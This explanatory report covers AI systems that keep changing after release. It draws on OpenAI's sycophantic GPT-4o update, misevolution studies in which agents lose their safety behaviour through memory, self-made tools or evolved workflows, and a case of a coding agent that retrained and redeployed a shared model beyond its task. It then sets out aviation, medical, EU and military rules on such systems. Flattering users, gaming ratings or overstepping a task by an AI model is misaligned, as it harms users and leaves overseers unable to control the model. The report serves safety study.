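In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

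The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A flattering answer can get a thumbs-up within seconds, while the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear, and the user may never connect it to the advice.

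OpenAI tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave more weight to the automated and A/B test results than to the expert testers' impressions.

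The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI now treats behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results are good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and give more weight to the judgement of people who try the model by hand.

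GPT-4o didn't learn continuously. OpenAI had released five major updates in about a year, so it had far more time to examine each one than a five-hour cycle allows. The flattering update still passed every automated check, and users in the A/B test preferred it, although Cursor argues that users should expose a bad model. If OpenAI had been releasing a checkpoint every five hours, it would have released about 14 more in the three days before the problem became clear, each trained partly on the reactions of people who enjoyed being flattered.

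### What checkpoints preserve

Composer stays fixed between releases, so Cursor can test each version before releasing it to users. The F-15's pilots, by contrast, flew with weights that no one had tested. During Composer's main training, Cursor runs each evaluation on a frozen copy of its production software so that differences in the scores come from the model.

CursorBench is also harder to game than a public benchmark. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that its tasks come from real sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the technical report, the median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter. Other tests cover ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that need an answer but no edit. But Cursor's engineers may not work like its customers, and each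 test covers only behaviour that someone thought to include.

Cursor can also return to a saved checkpoint, as OpenAI did. But restoring old weights doesn't fix the reward. If Cursor had returned to an earlier Composer without penalising broken calls, further training would probably have produced them again. Any code that users accepted from the faulty version would also stay in their programs.

### Slow change across many releases

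A five-hour retraining cycle repeats about 1,750 times a year. If every release lowered the share of edits that users keep by one part in 10,000, no single release would show a significant decline, but a share of 80% would fall to 67% after a year.

An A/B test of each release could not detect this. By a standard rule of thumb, the number of edits needed in each group is about

*n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*²

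where *q* is the share of edits kept and *d* the difference to be detected. At 80%, finding a relative fall of 1% takes about 40,000 edits in each group. Finding a fall of one part in 10,000 takes 400 million. Better statistics help only a little. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) combined the ratings of real users with a model's predictions of satisfaction, in data from more than 15,000 users of a coding agent, and narrowed the margins of error by 40%. That is worth about 2.8 times as much data.

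Comparing saved checkpoints is a better solution. If Cursor gave some users the current version and others one from a year earlier, a fall from 80% to 67% would show up in a few hundred edits. Both groups would be working at the same time, so changes in users or their projects would not distort the result. Robinson mentions A/B tests between checkpoints, but Cursor's accounts of live training don't describe any regular comparison with a much older one.

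Some effects also take longer to appear than one release cycle. With a release every five hours, by the time Cursor learned which edits survive for a month, the model that made them would be 144 releases old. A security hole or a design that makes later work harder may take even longer to appear, so neither can affect the decision to release. Jackson and colleagues expect a related difficulty as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. They expect feedback to be clearer, because users will judge finished work, but less frequent. If it takes longer than five hours to arrive, Cursor will have to slow the cycle or train on reactions to models it has already replaced.

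Major releases may limit how far the weights drift. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, a publicly available model. If Cursor did not carry the live-trained weights across, Composer 2.5 discarded the changes that had built up in them, much as RDumb's periodic resets do for vision models. The rewards and tests can still carry a bias from one model to the next. A new Composer trained to earn the same approval from the same users could drift in the same direction again.

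## Agents that change their own memory, tools and weights

Composer's weights changed only when Cursor released a new checkpoint, but agents built on language models can also change between releases. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can improve without a new model, for example by learning to choose the right tool or to check that a task is finished. Some agents can even retrain the model that runs them.

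### Learning with fixed weights

An agent built on a language model can learn without any change to the model's weights, because the model's replies also depend on the text it receives. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles that text for each task and can include information the agent recorded earlier. Suppose a coding agent spends 20 minutes finding out that a project's tests fail unless a database is running, and saves a note about it. The next day, the harness adds the note to the prompt, and the agent starts the database before running the tests.

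Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe an agent as four parts that can change:

θ = (model, memory, tools, workflow)

The memory holds notes and records of past cases, and the harness retrieves the ones that resemble the current task. Tools are programs the agent can run, including those it has written or downloaded. The workflow is the sequence of steps, such as writing three answers and picking the best. After each task, an update rule *f* changes one or more of the parts:

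θ(new) = *f*(θ(old), record of the task, feedback)

An agent's written memory creates an adaptation loop like the PX4 drone's, but it has no adaptation rate that an engineer can turn down. One saved sentence may have no effect, or it may change how the agent handles every later task.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a change to an agent as self-evolution only if it persists and affects later work. Repairing a customer's program does not change the agent itself, but saving a debugging tool and using it on later tasks does.

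The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) edited its own code and raised its score from 17% to 53% on a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Nobody retrained the underlying model, so testing it alone would not have shown the improvement.

Testing one model with one harness isn't enough either. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models in three harnesses, each with its own memory or one of three external memory systems. The models differed widely in how they used the same harness and memory, so *SCLATE* recommends evaluating model, harness and memory together. That makes 120 combinations, without counting differences in what each memory contains.

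### What an agent learns from its past cases

Shao and colleagues tested whether this kind of learning makes agents less safe. They define misevolution as harmful changes that arise as a side effect of an agent's normal learning, with or without an attacker.

Shao and colleagues' first memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent that summarises strategies from its past work, running on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Without its stored strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and 0.6% of the attacks succeeded. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and 20.6% succeeded. The remaining 25% were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

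The weights were the same in both tests, so an evaluator who tested only the model would have reported a refusal rate of 99.4%. The comparison does not show which strategies lowered the refusal rate. Advice on completing coding tasks might weaken refusals regardless of its content, because it fills the prompt with reasons to do the task.

In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave seven models a history of past actions and the feedback each had received, followed by a new request. They wrote 40 such cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Without a history, no model acted unsafely. With one, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in more than 60% of cases, choosing actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a history involving reassurance and breathing exercises,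 offered the same to a user who had been shot. Because Shao and colleagues wrote the histories by hand, these rates measure how easily a bad history misleads a model, not how often a working agent would build one up.

To see whether an agent could build up a bad history without such help, they simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-72B and stored its own cases as it went, and every ten rounds they gave it ten test requests. Its safety held steady until it collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. From this it learned that refunds lead to high ratings.

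Retrieval helps to explain why the change was so abrupt. Suppose an agent copies the best-rated past case that resembles the current request. It has no undeserved refund to copy until it grants one. After that, it retrieves that case into its prompt for every similar request, and each new refund probably adds another highly rated example. A single memory can thus determine the agent's next action, whereas a single training example usually changes a model's weights only slightly.

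This agent would have passed a test at round 50. Ten requests are also a small sample, since an agent that acts unsafely one time in ten would pass all ten about 35% of the time. Nobody could have predicted from the code that the collapse would come at round 60, because it depended on when a customer made an unreasonable request and how that customer rated the answer.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found a similar dependence on history in agents' performance. They ran two memory-based methods several times and shuffled the tasks. Learning could amplify the run-to-run variation already present on complex tasks, and improvement depended heavily on task order. Earlier studies had often used a default order that worked as a hidden curriculum, so the improvements they reported might not appear in a workplace where tasks arrive in any order. An engineer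 would need to know the task order to predict how much an agent with a memory will improve, whereas the order of upsets made no difference to the small adaptive controller's final gain.

### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes a tool for one job may later use it on a job with different risks. Shao and colleagues tested this by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as unpacking an archive file, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool. The second was similar but risky. For example, the archive might overwrite files outside the chosen folder.

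Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. In 34.5% of all cases, the saved tool had a security flaw. In another 31%, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new task required. These figures don't measure how much of the risk comes from reuse, because an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistakes.

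A tool that was adequate when an agent wrote it can later cause harm. For example, one agent wrote a program to remove personal details such as names and phone numbers from customer records. It then used the program on medical records, where the program left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

Agents were much worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular open-source projects, making 371 samples, and asked six models to package them as tools. GPT-4o refused one sample, and Qwen3-235B, which refused the most, refused 27.

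Changes to the workflow can weaken safety even if every step looks harmless. The program AFlow searched for the workflow that scored best on ordinary coding problems, using Qwen2.5-72B. It started with a single step that wrote an answer, and after 20 rounds the best workflow wrote three answers independently and selected one. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

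Shao and colleagues found that the selection step sometimes preferred a detailed, working piece of malicious code to a harmless imitation. Simple arithmetic shows how much a step like this could matter. If each answer were a refusal 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the selection step always preferred an answer that was not a refusal, the whole workflow would refuse only when all three did:

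0.363³ = 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck because three answers to the same request are unlikely to be independent. Safety filters that test one proposal at a time have the same weakness when a planner can keep submitting new ones.

### Training on self-made tasks

Some systems change their weights by training on tasks they invent. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained by another method, AgentGen. All were less safe after training.

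They also repeated the Absolute-Zero training for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, whereas the customer service agent's had collapsed suddenly. Regular tests are therefore more likely to catch the decline early in a self-training model, provided someone compares each result with the original model's result as well as with the previous one.

Safety declined even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A third system, SEAgent, learned to operate a computer by practising the parts of tasks where it had failed. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

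### What the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies, mostly extra instructions. They told agents to treat memories as references and decide each case independently. They also added a safety reminder to the selection step of the evolved workflow.

| What the agent had changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refusals of harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
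| Memory of rated past cases | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Each remedy in the table recovered only about a quarter of the loss. Changed weights were no easier to repair. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its starting level.

The most effective instruction told agents to assess a downloaded project before packaging it. The refusal rate for malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0% with Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even at the higher rates, if errors were independent, an agent that encountered three malicious projects would accept at least one about two-thirds of the time. These figures cover only malicious projects, so they don't show how many useful tools the instruction would block.

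Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new agent-written tool for flaws and having a second model check it again at each reuse. They did not test either step. Scanning would not help in the 31% of cases in which the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, so much of the benefit would have to come from the checks at reuse.

These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages probably don't hold for current models. The experiments are stronger evidence that safety can change while the weights stay fixed than they are of how far it will fall in a particular product.

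### Learning new things without losing old ones

Letting an agent save less can reduce these risks, but the agent also learns less. Training a network on new data can overwrite what it knew, so its ability to take in new knowledge (plasticity) conflicts with its ability to keep useful knowledge (stability). A written memory seems to avoid this conflict, because adding a note doesn't delete the earlier ones.

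*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that external memory only moves the conflict elsewhere. The old note still exists, but the harness has to find it among the others and fit it into the prompt. If the agent saves notes too freely, duplicates and contradictions build up. Suppose ten notes match the task equally well, nine of them are out of date, and the harness retrieves five. The current note then reaches the prompt half the time. With 19 outdated notes, it gets there a quarter of the time.

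*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) measures stability and plasticity separately by giving agents a series of tasks that switches from one variant to another. Improvement on the first task of a new variant counts as stability, because the agent has had no feedback on that variant and can only use what it learned before. Further improvement within the variant counts as plasticity. For example, if an agent scores 50 without learning, 60 on the first task after a switch and 75 a few tasks later, the first 10 points of improvement count as stability and the next 15 as plasticity.

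The balance depended on the memory system as well as the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent that compiled its observations in a notepad had the most stable learning but adapted less well to new information. The two setups that adapted fastest within a variant were one that relied on in-context learning, in which the model learns from examples in its prompt, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

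Neither measure separates good lessons from bad. A very stable memory would have kept the customer service agent's bad rule about refunds, and a very plastic one might have adopted it sooner. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends comparing each agent with a copy whose memory is frozen, which would at least show whether the new notes help or harm.

### A repair that replaced the model

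A change to an agent's memory usually affects only that agent. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular described an agent whose change reached every program that shared its model. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* examines a setup that organisations may use when they run an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own computers. One copy of the model powered a coding agent, and another copy, loaded from the same checkpoint, powered an application that the agent maintained.

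The application translated plain requests into commands in kelp, a query language Irregular invented for the experiment. At the start, the application scored 0% on the test queries. Irregular told the coding agent that users were getting wrong outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training or replacing the model. The agent had access to the application's code, local tests, training software and the model's weights, and it could deploy a new version.

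While fixing someone else's bug, the agent identified the shared model as the source. It then retrained the model and replaced the old version for both the application and future instances of itself.

Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

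The problem is that the instruction specified a goal but not the means. The agent had technical permission for each step, but nobody had decided that a request to fix wrong translations should include replacing a model that other programs used. These results don't show that agents want to alter themselves. No model could have known an invented language beforehand, and retraining is a normal way to teach a model a new language, so an engineer with the same access might have considered the same repair.

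Irregular also showed two lasting side effects of retraining. A retrained model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and coding agent that used the model. An operator can find a bad note in a memory file by reading it, but has to test the model to find a lost refusal.

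### Safeguards for lasting changes

Versioned memory is the simplest safeguard. The harness keeps dated copies of the notes, tools and workflow, so an operator can restore an earlier set. As long as the weights are fixed, this should restore the agent's earlier behaviour, apart from random variation between replies. None of these experiments tested such a rollback directly. The closest evidence is that the models to which Shao and colleagues gave rated histories made no unsafe choices when the histories were absent. An operator of the customer service agent could have restored the copy from round 50 and lost at most ten rounds of learning. But someone would first have had to notice the collapse, and by then the refunds would already have been paid.

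Restoring the agent also does not undo its past work. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measured the effect of that work in 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, taken from 50 Python projects. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code they had changed themselves. Building on their own changes lowered the share of tasks they solved by 5.6 percentage points on average, with a decline in all ten combinations of model and coding system. Most of the decline came from earlier tests that the agents had left failing, rather than from code that was harder to maintain. Mistakes that an agent leaves in a project can therefore affect its later work even if the agent has no memory.

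A second safeguard is to require approval before a change becomes permanent. O'Brien (2026), in *Who Governs What an Agent Learns?*, argues for mechanisms that bind an agent to an approved model of the world. Researchers have tested automatic forms of approval, mainly to improve performance.

In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent doing simulated household tasks often reached its reply length limit while still reasoning, so it took no action on that step. A 27-billion-parameter version diagnosed this problem, measured the effects of possible edits and changed one block of its own weights. It took no action on 39.5% of steps with the edit, compared with 45.9% without it, and the improvement lasted. A 9-billion-parameter version edited itself without asking for a test, and its edit failed the later confirmation. This supports testing an edit before keeping it, although the two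 agents also differed in size.

The choice of test also affects how much an agent appears to improve. *RRSI* (2026) limits how many edits an agent may make to its harness at once and uses a critic to reject those that suit only a particular benchmark. Scores rose by up to 14.1 points on the tasks used to select the edits but by at most 4.7 points on five other benchmarks, so an approver who saw only the first figure would overestimate the improvement on other tasks.

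In *Predict Before You Modify* (2026), a second model predicts which tasks will succeed before an agent tests a proposed change to itself, and the agent may revise the proposal. The predictor then learns from the outcomes. This method raised average performance by up to 46% compared with a similar system without forecasts, and the forecasts became more accurate over time. Forecasting makes the next change more predictable, but it adds another learning component that someone has to check.

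All three methods judge changes by how well the agent does its tasks. The workflow that nearly eliminated refusals would have passed this approval easily, since AFlow chose it for its high score. Approval can protect safety only if the tests include harmful requests and other situations in which the agent should hold back. Testing each change separately may also not be enough, because a sound tool and a harmless note could each pass and still cause problems together, much as OpenAI's separate changes to GPT-4o did. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists interacting updates among the field's central constraints.

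The third safeguard separates the authority to train a model from the authority to deploy it. Irregular recommends controlling both whether an agent's task includes changing the model and how the changed model is evaluated and approved. An agent could then propose a retrained model, but a person or an independent system would decide whether to deploy it. Irregular found that access to training tools and weights made retraining more likely, which supports limiting that access. The finding doesn't show how often a separate approver would catch a harmful model.

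Whether an approver would catch such problems depends on what they examine. Someone who tested only the kelp translations could release a model that no longer refused harmful requests. Testing it with a standard set of those requests might reveal the change, but secrets the model has absorbed are harder to find by questioning it, because the approver would have to guess what to ask. Checking the training data before the agent uses it would be more direct, and the approver would have to step in before training as well as before deployment.

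## Rules for systems that change in service

When an agent retrains its own model, someone needs to approve the result. In aviation, medicine and some other fields, the law specifies who must approve it and what they have to examine. The approval can apply to one fixed version of a system or to how the system is allowed to change.

| Field | What approval covers | What a later change requires | Learning during operation |
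|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation | One fixed version | Assurance of the changed version | EU regulators don't allow it in certified systems; US regulators treat it as a research topic |
| Medical devices in the US | A version, and optionally a plan for changing it | No new application if the plan covers the change | Possible if the plan covers it |
| High-risk AI in the EU | The system, including changes that its provider described beforehand | A new assessment if the change is substantial | Allowed, with a duty to control feedback loops |
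| US military weapons | A tested version | Retesting | Allowed in principle, but the changes trigger retesting |

### Software that is finished before it flies

Aviation authorities assume that engineers can specify a system's correct behaviour, predict it and verify it before the system goes into operation. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, adaptive systems are a problem for certification because they may violate this assumption. The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, has up to 71 objectives, and the number that apply depends on how much harm a failure could do. It centres on evidence that links each requirement to a design, then to lines of code and to tests, and an inspector can follow these links in either direction.

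PX4's hover thrust estimator was not built to this standard, but it can serve as an example. An engineer could write a requirement that the estimate must stay within 0.2 of its preset value, point to the code that enforces the limit, and test it. If the drone then learns a value of 0.43, an inspector can trace the limit and the learning rule to requirements, but not the value itself, which came from the load and weather during that flight.

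DO-178C also sets targets for how much of the code the tests must exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This works well for software with many branches, such as a warning that sounds if the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, but adaptation code may have almost none. The small controller with the stability proof updates its gain with a few multiplications and an addition. One short test would exercise every line, but it would not reveal that sensor noise could push the gain past its stable limit after 23 minutes.

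The FAA notes that engineers cannot trace a neural network's thousands of weights to higher-level requirements, even if the weights are frozen. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes CoDANN II, a European study of neural networks in aviation, which found that the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic". The paper adds that a fixed model may give different outputs for identical inputs if it samples its outputs randomly, as many language models do. Freezing a network means that inspectors can test it without it changing, but they must still rely more on testing than they would with conventional code.

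### The DO-178 objectives applied to an adaptive controller

Wilkinson and colleagues examined whether the existing standard, DO-178C, could be applied to adaptive systems. They found it extremely difficult to say which of its objectives suit adaptive systems in general, because the systems differ so much, but possible for a specific system. The Honeywell team members therefore chose an example controller and worked out how its adaptation affected each objective. They also identified additional system-level objectives that might be needed for adequate verification, and stressed that engineers should consider adaptation from the system level onwards.

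The Rohrs counterexample shows why checking the software alone is not enough. A perfect implementation of that controller would pass every test of the code against its design, yet still go unstable on the real machine because the designer's model left out two lags. Catching the error requires a specification that covers the controller and the machine together, such as a minimum delay that the loop must tolerate while its gains are changing. The thruster switch on the X-15 had a similar flaw. It worked as intended, but its designers had assumed that a high gain always meant thin air.

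An adaptive controller could still be certified, but this would be expensive because the applicant would have to repeat much of the analysis for each design. A finding about one controller may not hold for another. Wilkinson and colleagues noted in 2016 that adaptive systems had worked well in applications from industrial plants to missile guidance, but that civil aviation had not used them.

### Why the FAA separates "learning AI" from "learned AI"

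The FAA's 2024 roadmap treats systems that keep learning in service separately from those that don't, because nobody can qualify each version of a system that keeps learning. The research drone from Zurich produced a new policy every five seconds, and the F-15's network updated its weights 80 times a second. Even a one-minute assessment would end after the version being assessed had been replaced.

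The FAA expects to apply its existing rules to learned AI, with new methods of assurance. The manufacturer may record data in service and use them to train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before release. The FAA accepts that this limits how often manufacturers can update their systems, and it wants assurance methods that require less work for smaller revisions.

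Cursor's Composer would fall on the learned side of this line, despite its five-hour update cycle, because each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it. An agent with fixed weights and a growing memory seems to belong on the other side. A regulator who asked only whether the weights were frozen would misclassify the customer service agent that learned to grant refunds.

According to the FAA, safety assurance for learning AI can be built into either the operating environment or the learning process. A Simplex filter is an example of the first approach, and testing each update before it takes effect is an example of the second. The FAA regards learning AI as a research topic and suggests that it may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

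Recurrent certification examines a system only at particular moments, so it can detect gradual decline but could miss a sudden collapse like the refund agent's. For sudden changes, the regulator would also need continuous monitoring and a fallback that works at short notice.

The FAA plans to gain experience where failures do the least harm, including on experimental aircraft and small drones. It suggests allowing AI first in functions whose failure would have only minor effects, then in more critical ones. This is sensible, though the evidence may not transfer well. Online learning is most useful after severe damage or in unforeseen conditions, and years of uneventful flights with a minor function would provide little evidence about how it performs in either case.

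### Europe's limits on criticality and online learning

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out more specific limits in a March 2024 concept paper. Aviation engineers give each hardware or software item an assurance level, from A for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe down to D for those with minor effects. EASA said it would initially accept the following:

- **Supervised learning**, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only where the component contains no level A or B items.
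- **Unsupervised learning**, in which the examples have no labels, only at level D.

Equivalent limits apply to air traffic software. EASA set the limits because there are no accepted methods yet for meeting some of its objectives at the highest levels. One such objective is to bound how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA also ruled out lowering the assurance level of items inside a machine learning component, and said it would revisit the limits as experience grows.

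These limits apply to models that are frozen when EASA approves them. The concept paper excludes online learning at every assurance level. It also excludes reinforcement learning, and covers only AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2).

EASA carried this approach into its first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the rulemaking on the 2024 concept paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said it does not permit continuous or online learning during operation in certified environments. Developers are to train models offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process, while operators monitor performance in service.

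The rules are not yet final. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, covering specific areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second proposal. ED-324, the industry standard meant to support such approvals, was still in development in June, with a target of December 2026.

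In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3 (advanced automation), where the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA did not mention online learning in its announcement. Adding reinforcement learning does not imply online learning, because a developer can train a policy by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it.

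Some in the industry want to move even more slowly. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical functions. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, said in the same article that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

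### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a change to a medical device before the manufacturer makes it. Normally, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device has to apply to the FDA again. For software that improves with new data, this can lead to repeated applications, or to manufacturers leaving known weaknesses in place to avoid applying again.

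A manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still need an application. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

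Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists what a plan should contain. Take software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. Its plan might read as follows:

1. **The planned changes.** The manufacturer will retrain the model on images from new types of scanner. The purpose of the device will stay the same.
2. **The method for developing, validating and introducing them.** Three radiologists will label the new images. The manufacturer will test each version on images that it did not use for training, and will release it only if it finds at least 90% of tumours and raises false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy patients.
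3. **The effect of the changes.** Training on new scanners might make the model worse on old ones, so the manufacturer will report results for each type separately and keep the previous version available.

The numbers are invented, but they show how the plan changes what the FDA examines. The agency reviews the procedure that will produce and test later versions of the system, rather than the weights of every later version.

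The guidance does not rule out continuous learning. It covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that engineers release by hand, and a plan may allow versions to differ between hospitals. But the manufacturer must describe the changes specifically enough for the FDA to judge them, and must explain how it will validate them. A device that learned after every patient would need a test that it could run after every patient.

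No such test exists for many of the methods in earlier sections. Tent, for example, adapts a vision model to images that have no labels. If a hospital's X-ray software did the same, the hospital could measure whether the software's predictions had become more confident, but it couldn't tell whether they had become more accurate until biopsies and follow-up scans revealed the true diagnoses weeks later. A plan could require the device to wait for these results, but then it would update periodically rather than adapt to each image.

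In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that shows users how to move an ultrasound probe to get a good image of the heart. It was an early example of a device with an approved plan for future modifications, called a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA highlighted the manufacturer's use of this plan in its 2021 action plan for AI-based medical software. The case shows that the FDA will authorise a device together with a plan for updating it, but not that it would accept a device that retrains itself on each patient.

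The protection depends on how the manufacturer uses its tests. Suppose the test set has 400 images, and the manufacturer produces 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 90%. Chance moves each score by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 92.8% on average, and the manufacturer may release it as an improvement. Using fresh test images for each release would remove this apparent gain.

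Small losses could also add up over many releases, as they could with Composer. A plan can prevent this by comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised.

### Feedback loops and foreseen changes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly mentioning systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

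Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the input for future operations. Developers must address any remaining loops with suitable measures. The article also requires protection against attackers who manipulate training data. An attack of this kind raised Tent's error on other users' images.

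A hiring tool shows how such a loop works. Suppose the tool recommends applicants if it estimates at least a 50% chance that they will do well in the job. For graduates of one college, the true figure is 60%, but the tool's early data happen to suggest 40%. The tool recommends none of them, so the company hires none and no new data arrive to correct the estimate. If the tool overrates another college, the company hires some of its graduates, and the resulting data soon correct the estimate. Continued learning therefore corrects the overestimate but not the underestimate. A developer could break the loop by having the company interview some applicants regardless of the estimate, which would provide the missing data but take time.

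The duty to reduce such risks "as far as possible" is open to interpretation. Composer's tendency to ask questions to avoid risky edits also involved a loop between a model's outputs and its later training, and Cursor fixed it only after monitoring revealed it. Under a rule like Article 15, a regulator would have to decide whether the developer should have found the loophole before release.

Under Article 43, a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance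 and described them in the technical documentation. That description must also explain how the system will stay compliant.

The AI Act's description of future changes resembles the FDA's change control plan, but the checks on it can be weaker. The FDA reviews the plan before authorising the device. Under the AI Act, providers of most of the listed high-risk systems assess their own conformity. Such a provider writes the description, judges it adequate, and later decides whether a particular change falls within it. Regulators can inspect the documents afterwards.

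It is also unclear how specific "determined in advance" has to be. A developer cannot list every value that a learning system will reach, so the description would have to set limits, as PX4 does for hover thrust. Limits are easy to set for a single number with a known effect. The developer of the refund agent could have written that it would "learn from rated cases", but that description would have covered the harmful lesson as well as the useful ones. A better description would limit the results, for instance by capping the refunds that the agent may grant without approval.

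As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Developers need to check which dates are in force.

For aircraft, the Act works mainly through aviation law. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 15. The same requirements therefore lead to different results in different industries. A provider of hiring software may let it keep learning if the provider controls the feedback loops, while EASA would not certify an aircraft system that keeps learning in service. The Act allows both results because it sets conditions for systems that learn but doesn't oblige a regulator to accept them. A pilot also can't wait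 until the next day to review a doubtful control command, as an employer can with a doubtful shortlist.

### Retesting weapons

Under the January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, any change made after a weapon's initial operational testing must go through verification and testing to determine whether critical safety features have degraded. This includes regression testing, in which engineers repeat earlier tests to find out whether the change has broken something that used to work. They also have to identify any new operating states, or conditions the weapon can enter, such as a mode in which it searches for a target.

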